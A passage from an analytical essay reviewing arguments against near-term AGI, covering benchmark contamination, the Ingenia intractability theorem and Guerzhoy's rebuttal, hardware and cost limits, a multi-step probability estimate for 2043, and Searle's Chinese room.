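Landgrebe and Smith had also set a stricter standard than either experiment used. They required spoken conversations of any length, with a machine that could see the other person and take the initiative, and without the person having to make any special effort because they were talking to a machine. The five-minute result does not meet that standard, and Landgrebe and Smith had already rejected Turing's own version of the test as a criterion for AGI.

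But the result does contradict Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that most people would rapidly sense something was wrong with a machine's conversation. The participants knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, and with GPT-4.5 most of them still chose wrongly. Conversations still vary enormously and leave much unsaid, but these obstacles, which Landgrebe and Smith called insurmountable, did not prevent the result.

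### What is wrong with the benchmarks

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that rising scores on AI benchmarks, or standard tests, are poor evidence of general intelligence. One reason is contamination, where test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model can score well by remembering them. Researchers have found that some commercial models could guess answer options that had been deliberately hidden, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data.

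The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. The best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

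Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look worse. The 59.4% applies only to problems the model had trouble with, so it probably overstates how common flaws were in the whole benchmark.

Landgrebe and Smith report that when SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with some problems from private code, came out, leading models scored only about 23% on it. Comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the new problems were also longer and harder, so training-data contamination explains only part of the difference.

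Public rankings based on users' votes have problems too. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Most of this criticism is sound, and they do not overstate its implications. They concede that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. They also call language models "very effective and efficient" for programming when people carefully review the output.

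### Games that nobody has seen before

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail, on tests free of contamination and gaming, when they meet "token sequences that are absent from their training material". A language model divides text into pieces called tokens. Taken literally, the prediction is already false, because almost any long message is a new sequence, and no training data contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026. A more reasonable version is that machines will fail in unfamiliar kinds of situation.

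ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, comes fairly close to testing this. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's developers, describes plans for hundreds of new environments that would be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The player has to explore each game, work out its goal and make a plan. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with six games, each with eight to ten levels, where every new level introduced new mechanics. The organisers kept three of the games private and used them for the final ranking.

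When the full test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributed the gap partly to how models explored and revised their guesses. At that point the results fitted Landgrebe and Smith's prediction very well.

In the eight months to November, the best score on the standard set-up rose from under 1% to 79%. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Astra also became the first model to score 100%, but on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified that result, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The perfect score shows what Astra could do with suitable support, but the standard scores are better for comparing models, because a company's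 own models may benefit from software designed around them.

Landgrebe and Smith could object that developers had time to train their models on similar games. That may well have helped, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable to training aimed at them. But training on some games helps with different ones only if the model has learned something general. People who play a lot of computer games also pick up new ones faster.

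They have a better objection, which is that each game runs on a computer under fixed rules and is therefore a logic system in their sense. Success at such games doesn't show that a machine can handle a stock market or a family quarrel, where other people react to what it does and the rules may change. The results are therefore strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar tasks, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they cannot cope with complex systems.

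## The argument that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues argue that nobody can find a program that matches a human mind by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take far too long. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they accept that such a program could exist. Their argument relies on a theorem in computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

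### Hard puzzles with easy cases

Suppose a host is planning a dinner for up to four guests, under four rules:

- Ann or Ben must come.
- Ann comes only if Cora comes.
- Cora comes only if Dev comes.
- Ann and Dev will not both come.

Each guest can come or stay away, which makes 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible guest lists. The host could check them all, but reasoning from the rules is quicker. If Ann comes, Cora must come, so Dev must come too, and that breaks the last rule. Ann therefore stays away, and Ben must come. Cora and Dev can then both come without breaking a rule.

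With 100 guests there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible lists, but the quick method would still work. Each rule involves only two people, so once the host decides about one of them, either the rule is satisfied or only one choice remains for the other. The host guesses, follows the consequences, and tries the opposite guess if they lead to a contradiction. If both guesses fail, the puzzle has no solution. If a guess causes no contradiction, the host can keep it, so 100 guests need at most 200 guesses.

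This method can fail when rules involve three people. If at least one of Ann, Ben and Cora must come, ruling out Ann still leaves a choice, which may lead to further choices. Computer scientists call the general puzzle SAT, and the version with two people per rule 2-SAT. A method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n<sup>2</sup>. An efficient method for every SAT puzzle would also give efficient methods for NP, a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Problems at least as hard as SAT are called NP-hard, and theorists usually treat them as intractable.

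That is a statement about the worst case. It means that no efficient method solves every SAT puzzle, but many puzzles are easy, including all those in 2-SAT. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar result for neural networks, a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest. For a network with just three units, deciding whether any choice of weights would classify a set of examples perfectly is NP-hard. Developers still train networks with billions of weights, because they can accept an imperfect fit and their data are not the worst case.

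The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* holds that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. But encryption works because cryptographers choose problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst ones. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, said that AI and other advances were bringing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, yet had not broken modern encryption.

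Theorists use a reduction to prove that a new problem is hard. Suppose someone can quickly rewrite any dinner puzzle as a school timetable, so that completing the timetable solves the puzzle. An efficient method for all timetables would then solve all dinner puzzles efficiently, so timetabling must be at least as hard. But if the rewritten timetables have clashes that no real school has, the reduction does not show that real schools' timetables are hard.

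### Dr Ingenia's task

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real engineer. Dr Ingenia can sample human behaviour without errors or bias and use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.

Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. The samples come from a distribution D, and n is the length of a situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that satisfies:

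Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation with one of B<sub>s</sub>, the behaviours that people might show in it. The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, that rate is 1%. The margin over chance, ε(n), can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. For situations 1,000 digits long, a margin of 1/n<sup>2</sup> would be one in a million. Dr Ingenia needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way.

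Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, which implies that a suitable program exists. Their Ingenia theorem, however, states that finding one is intractable. Although they describe the target as human-like, their formula measures only a program's behaviour and sets a standard far below human-level performance.

### The proof

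The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The data are pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n digits and y is a single digit, 0 or 1. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
2. No program of size at most k is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n^c</sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

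If n is 100 and c is 1/2, the limit in the second case is about 50.1%. The solver has to decide which case applies. This problem is intractable, even though perfection and near-chance seem easy to tell apart. The intractability follows from a theorem about learning efficient programs that Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

The reduction runs as follows:

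1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K = k, and let M learn from the data.
3. Repeat this many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If the best program does clearly better than 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.
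5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible if that problem is intractable. So M does not exist.

### What the theorem's authors concluded

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even a coherent part of one, such as language or perception. Engineers could not avoid this problem by modelling the parts separately, because an efficient way to make and join the parts would be an efficient way to make the whole.

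They also write that AI, however much it improves, will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". But a program can fail in that many situations and still handle nearly all of them well. About 10<sup>30</sup> situations can be described with 100 binary digits, so a program that handled 99.9% of them well would still fail in about 10<sup>27</sup>. People would presumably fail in a huge number too.

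Their claim that existing systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard is hard to believe, at least for conversation. A random string of letters is almost never something a person would say, whereas most participants in Jones and Bergen's Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human. The theorem does not contradict that result, because it gives no figure for situations of any particular length.

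### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in November 2024, and the journal that had published the theorem accepted his paper for publication in 2026. In a revised version of *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is about a different problem from the one described in the original paper.

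The trouble is that D has two meanings. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The second step of the reduction gives M data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble anything people do. A method that learns human behaviour well might learn nothing from such data, in which case the proof produces no contradiction.

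The proof does work if M has to learn from every such distribution, as the paper's appendix requires. But then it shows only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples, which, as Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have broadly known since the 1980s. An AI company doesn't need to meet either of the worst-case requirements in a standard model of learning, which Hirahara and Nanashima explain in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*: the learner must learn every function in a class, and must do so on every distribution of examples.

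Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves, so a program that learns from their games can ignore most conceivable moves.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof doesn't depend on the data being about people. The same reasoning would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled images, yet a neural network learned to do this in 2012. He adds a much easier task in case anyone thinks that ImageNet really was intractable and the researchers were lucky. The proof would also rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

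Van Rooij and colleagues stress the condition that a computer can sample D efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows data quite unlike human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a message into digits that look random. A computer can produce any number of such examples, but nobody knows how to learn the pattern from them.

They also argue that real engineers must face an even harder task than Dr Ingenia, because Dr Ingenia has ideal conditions. But Dr Ingenia's task may be harder in another respect, since it requires coping with every efficiently sampled distribution and the real task does not. The theorem therefore does not establish a minimum difficulty for the real task.

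### Inductive bias

Anyone who learns from examples has to guess about cases the examples leave out. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but infinitely many rules fit those four numbers, including some that give 37 next. A learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others is its inductive bias. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner is best on every possible problem, but one with a suitable bias can do very well on a particular problem.

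The network that learned ImageNet in 2012 was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small detectors all over a picture. This builds in the assumption that an edge or a wheel looks much the same wherever it appears. In a black-and-white picture, a detector that covers three pixels by three needs nine weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a 200 × 200 picture needs 40,000. A convolutional network therefore has far fewer weights to learn and usually needs fewer examples. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture, this assumption would not help.

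The Ingenia theorem shows that every efficient learning method fails on some distribution. To rule out AGI, a theorist would have to show that every efficient method fails on the particular distribution that people produce, including methods whose bias suits that distribution.

Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is achievable. He accepts that nobody may ever find the right inductive bias for it, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Their more modest conclusion holds despite his criticism, because a company would need a method that is sure to work in a reasonable time to justify calling AGI inevitable.

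### What a valid proof would need

A valid proof would need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a reduction whose rewritten problems fall within that definition. The equivalent for the dinner puzzles would be rewriting them as timetables that real schools might have.

Someone might meet this requirement by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include the output of unlearnable ones. But people have limited memories and usually work through a long algorithm on paper. As Guerzhoy points out, a machine may find the algorithm much easier to learn if it can see the written steps. If it can't see them, the test may be unfair. For example, nobody, however intelligent, can predict the result of encrypting a letter with a random secret key that is used only once, unless they have the key. The algorithms people carry out also tend to exist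 as computer code, which a machine can learn from. To repair the argument, someone would therefore have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to intelligence.

Van Rooij and Guest do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy directly, and no one seems to have successfully repaired the argument. Their 2026 paper *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* still cites the theorem as showing that approximating human cognition is intractable. In Radboud University's report on their work, they compare AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they could explain them. The comparison is a good warning against confusing prediction with explanation. But the theorem requires only correct outputs, which a good tide table provides, so if AI models resemble tide tables, they are doing what the theorem is supposed to rule out.

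Other recent work supports Guerzhoy's emphasis on the distribution. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) considers a system's average score on a set of tasks when a critic can choose how often each task comes up. The critic can pick the system's worst task every time, so the system's guaranteed average is only its score on that task. By this standard, a skilled surgeon who cannot play the violin would have no guaranteed competence if violin playing were one of the tasks. The paper concludes that a claim about AGI has to specify the mix of tasks or restrict it in some way. The same should apply to claims that AGI is impossible.

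Theorists have also made progress on which distributions an efficient program can learn from. In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima showed that, for sequences of data, these are the distributions that allow a kind of compression based on predicting each item from those before it. Language models can compress human writing in roughly this way. This suggests that human writing is very different from the output of a hash function, though it does not prove that language models can learn everything people do.

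### Evolution and children

The theorem also assumes that P ≠ NP, or more precisely a slightly stronger conjecture that covers methods using random choices. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that such conjectures are widely believed but unproven, and thinks sceptics may not be entitled to assume them here. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event has happened.

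Evolution is not a direct counterexample to the theorem, because it did not learn from samples of human behaviour. It is better evidence against the wider claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any means. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, so its success does not show that engineers could do the same with the time and resources they have.

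Children are closer to Dr Ingenia's situation, since they learn largely from the people around them and become competent within a few years. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one kind of computational learner can learn human-like intelligence. But children start with brains shaped by evolution, and finding an equally good starting point may be the hardest part of building an AGI.

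Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) raise a weaker objection to learning from behaviour, one that does not rely on a theorem. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, they argue that some brain functions, such as lifelong learning and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. This could explain why AI systems are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The paper suggests that training on large sets of brain data might help, though nobody has yet collected enough.

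## Limits of hardware, energy and cost

Even if a feasible way to learn general intelligence exists, it might need more chips, electricity or money than anyone can supply. Dettmers argued this in "Why AGI Will Not Happen" (10 December 2025). He thinks people who expect AGI soon treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical" (quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, 2025).

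### The cost of moving data

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Small memories called caches sit close to the calculating units, so fetching from them is quick. A bigger cache takes up more room, so some of its contents are further away and slower to reach. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. In a plain wire, for instance, doubling the length doubles both the resistance and the capacitance, so a signal takes about four times as long. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they improve the wires much less.

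*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, found that the arithmetic speed of AI chips had doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) had doubled only every four. At those rates, in eight years a chip would become 11 times faster at arithmetic but only four times faster at fetching data from memory.

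Dettmers also claims that chips' performance per dollar stopped improving around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-off tricks, such as calculating with shorter numbers. A chip can do roughly twice as many calculations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and twice as many again with 4-bit ones, but after that there are few bits left to cut.

This matters because each improvement in AI needs much more computing than the last. According to the post, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion on frontpage, "If you want to get linear improvements, you need exponential resources". Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the one before. A developer who has just spent $1 billion then needs $10 billion for the next step, $100 billion for the one after and $1 trillion for the third. Better chips used to offset part of that growth. If they no longer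 do, spending has to grow as fast as computing, which is why Dettmers thought scaling had only a year or two left.

He had made a related argument years earlier, as a doctoral student, in an online comment posted as tim_dettmers. He wrote that the brain packs in far more computing than any silicon chip could, on about 20 watts, and that silicon built as densely would overheat. He concluded that AGI was "physically impossible with classical computers". By AGI he meant a machine that makes no silly mistakes, and he was much less pessimistic about one that merely outperforms people on average. He also expected chips to reach their physical limits "within a couple of years", after which models would not improve much. In December 2025 he still put the limit a year or two away, so his predicted date has moved back, as have the AGI dates he criticises.

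### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered within days in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu also leads work on chip software at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that developers waste most of their existing hardware. Leading training runs often reach only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and finished models often run below 10% when answering users. He added that the models of 2025 had been trained on old chips, and that clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips were barely in use.

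The first point matters less than it seems, because even perfect software could make a chip that runs at 20% of its speed only five times faster, and only once. Developers were increasing the computing in their largest training runs about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, so a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth. Many of the idle units are also waiting for data, which was Dettmers's complaint. Better software can reduce the amount of data that has to move, but it can't eliminate the distance the rest has to travel.

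Fu said in a joint appearance by the two men on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that AI agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip what to calculate and what to fetch. AI could therefore recover some of the waste. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expects a similar but temporary gain. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports his estimate that AI companies are about 35% as efficient as they could be at using chips to make new discoveries. Fully automating the researchers might raise that to 90%. He compares this gain to the jump from GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's early reasoning model, and expects developers to be short of chips again afterwards.

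Fu's second point, about models lagging behind hardware, was the better one, and it has since become possible to check.

### Chips and training runs since 2022

The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives estimates for the hardware behind three generations of models. The last row shows the hardware planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. All the speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, so none of the improvement comes from using lower-precision numbers.

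| Year | Chips | Calculations per second, each chip | Calculations per second, all chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 | 0.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The total grows about 150-fold. Better chips account for a factor of about 8, and buying more of them for a factor of about 18. The newest chip is two pieces of silicon in one package, each only 25% faster than the whole 2024 chip. Nvidia rates the three chips at roughly 400, 700 and 1,200 watts, so calculations per watt have nearly tripled. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that gains in the company's chips have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices. Dettmers therefore exaggerates when he says that chips have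 stopped improving, at least in energy efficiency, but he is right that most of the recent growth came from buying more of them.

Newer data weaken Dettmers's argument about moving data. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips by their memory and by how fast they communicate with each other, as well as by arithmetic. On this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Chip designers have apparently made progress on the bottleneck that Dettmers describes.

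Companies have also kept paying for more computing. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Spending can't grow fourfold a year for very long, because it would go from $40 billion to $2.6 trillion in three years. There are already some signs of strain. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The chip-industry newsletter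 SemiAnalysis reported in November 2026 that the data centres planned for 2027 were largely certain but those for 2028 were not, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

But people have made this prediction too early before. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* includes a joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) doubles every two years. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser pointed out in *AI and Compute* that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing as a landmark model of 2012, and said that such growth could not last long. That is an increase of about 5.3-fold a year. Growth later slowed, but only to about fourfold a year.

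Progress showed little sign of reaching a limit in 2026, the first of Dettmers's two years, as ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rise came from scaling and how much from better training methods. Further progress in 2027 would therefore count against his view of AI, but it would not quite settle his claim about scaling.

### Is AI getting cheaper?

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* distinguishes progress in what the best model can do from progress in how cheaply people can buy a given level of ability. Dettmers's argument is mostly about what the best model can do. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast.

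Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks over time. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could get 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a score first becomes possible, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later.

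Other methods give very different numbers:

| Source | What it measures | Fall in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | about 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Market prices, adjusted for quality | about 2-fold |
| Zhu | What buyers pay per completed task | none |

The last two rows come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 21,024 posted prices. Providers charge by the token, and newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token halves but a model uses twice as many, the task costs the same. Zhu thinks this is roughly what happened to buyers. This is compatible with the first two rows, because they track the price of a fixed level of ability, while many buyers spent what they saved on better models. Zhu's adjustment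 for quality is fragile, because leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data changed the estimated yearly fall in price by two-thirds.

Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies lose money, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy from investors. That is probably true of some prices. However, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Someone who runs one at home pays for the card and the electricity, so investors subsidise only the cost of training the model.

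None of this shows that the next level of ability is affordable, because a company can cut the cost of last year's model by a factor of 13 and still have to spend four times as much to build a better one.

### Ten conditions for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, turned such worries into a probability. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote for a contest that defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took this to mean machines in large-scale use by 2043 for less than $25 an hour, which excludes any AGI that costs more, however intelligent it is.

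They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met. The last two columns below are not theirs and are discussed later.

| Condition | Their estimate | If AI is easy | If AI is hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 30% | 2% |
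| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| Industry builds enough chips and power stations | 46% | 80% | 12% |
| Regulation does not delay it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **5.1%** | **0.0008%** |

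The first five estimates multiply to 1.06% and the last five to 37.7%, which gives an overall probability of 0.4%. Someone who accepts the last five estimates therefore can't reach an overall probability above 38%, even if they are certain that all the technical problems will be solved.

The total is sensitive to a few of the estimates. Raising the chance that AGI will be cheap to run from 16% to 80% multiplies the total by five, to 2%. Also raising the chance of fast learning from 40% to 80% brings it to 4%, and then doubling the estimate for chips and power to 92% brings it to 8%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to try changing the estimates themselves, and say that readers will find it hard to get above 10%.

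The 16% estimate depends heavily on how much computing a brain does. They estimate that a brain does 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> calculations a second, that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient, and that hardware will improve no more than about 100-fold in 15 years. This leaves a gap of 1,000, which closes only if an AGI needs far less computing than a brain. They allow for that, with a range of 10,000 times more or less. Judging by today's models, at least some human-level work does need much less. The 2024 chip in the earlier table does 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, a hundred-thousandth of their lower figure for the brain, and a consumer graphics card can run a fairly capable model. These models are not AGIs, and the missing abilities may need far more computing, but 16% still looks low now.

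### Objections to multiplying

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has named the mistake that often results the "multiple-stage fallacy". His best-known example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and got 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

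Estimates can go wrong by ignoring that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely, as the last two columns of the table illustrate. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, in ways that affect all five technical conditions at once. The average probability of each condition is still exactly what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, but the chance that all ten are met is the average of 5.1% and 0.0008%, which is 2.6%, more than six times their answer.

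They reply that they avoided this error, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier conditions have come true. For example, they expect companies in a world with AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war. The 2.6% therefore shows only how much the result depends on doing the conditioning well, and doesn't correct their estimate. Their 60% for robots may still be too low, because it applies to a world that already has AGIs that learn faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, and such a world could put millions of them to work on robotics.

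Another mistake is to treat one route as the only one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept their steps general to avoid this, and most of them are, but the condition that machines learn faster than people is narrower. It follows from the contest's definition, which requires quick training, but machines could take over most work without learning quickly. Each new surgeon needs more than ten years of training, whereas if a machine needed ten years, its makers could copy it as soon as it had finished.

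The remaining problem is that people don't like to assign a probability of 97% to anything uncertain. Ten estimates of 97% multiply to 74%, while ten of 85%, which sounds nearly as confident, multiply to 20%.

### Delay, high cost and "never"

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say AGI is possible and likely, and give much higher odds for the years after 2043. Dettmers says AGI will not happen, but his premises better support a delay.

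The claim that each further step of progress takes exponentially more resources rules out AGI only if more steps are needed than anyone will ever pay for, and nobody knows how many are needed. Slower growth in computing would mostly delay progress. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training runs will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years.

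The two essays disagree less about the physics than their titles suggest. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips of the present kind could still improve about 100-fold, the same figure Dettmers allowed in his old comment. It adds that other kinds of chips might bring the total to a millionfold, close to the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit of information, and that better software might contribute a factor of a trillion, though the software figure is very speculative. Dettmers's conclusion that artificial general intelligence will never happen requires all these other routes to fail, but his evidence is mainly about Nvidia's chips and the models that run on them. His best example of efficient computing, the human brain, counts against him because it shows that the power of a dim light bulb can be enough.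 He answers that engineers will probably never be able to build anything like it, but that claim is much less certain than a law of physics.

High running costs may not last either. If the first AGI cost $10,000 an hour to run, its price would fall to $25 an hour in a little over two years at Roodman and Bye's average rate of decline. If prices only halved each year, which is roughly Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, the same fall would take between eight and nine years.

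The case for a permanent barrier is strongest for physical work, which Dettmers includes in his definition. A robot plumber needs motors, sensors and hands as well as an AI model. Roodman and Bye found that AI got cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did. If robot bodies get cheaper only as fast as batteries did, machines could match people at desk work many years before they can fix a pipe for less than a plumber charges.

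## What would count as having built AGI

Even if a machine did every desk job as well as people do, at a price employers would pay, some philosophers would say that it understood nothing it was doing. Other critics would say that nobody had defined AGI clearly enough for any machine to qualify.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a machine could do everything right without understanding anything. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes for the reply and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what they mean, or even that they are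 answers.

A computer running a program does what Searle does in the room. He later set out the argument in premises:

1. A program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The story of the room supports the third premise.

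One objection discussed in Searle's paper, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

That answer isn't decisive. If a friend asked this man in English about his childhood, he would describe his own, but if someone asked in Chinese, the rules might produce a detailed story about growing up in Chengdu, which he couldn't understand. He can truthfully say in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, but the dispute is about whether he is now running something else that does.

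Proponents of the robot reply accept that a computer in a box understands nothing, but argue that it would understand if it controlled a robot that could see, walk and pick up a dumpling. Searle answered that the robot's camera would just send him more symbols. He could follow rules for those too, and send out symbols that moved the robot's arms, without knowing about the camera or the arms. He also pointed out that the reply's proponents concede that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols, since they add a connection to the world.

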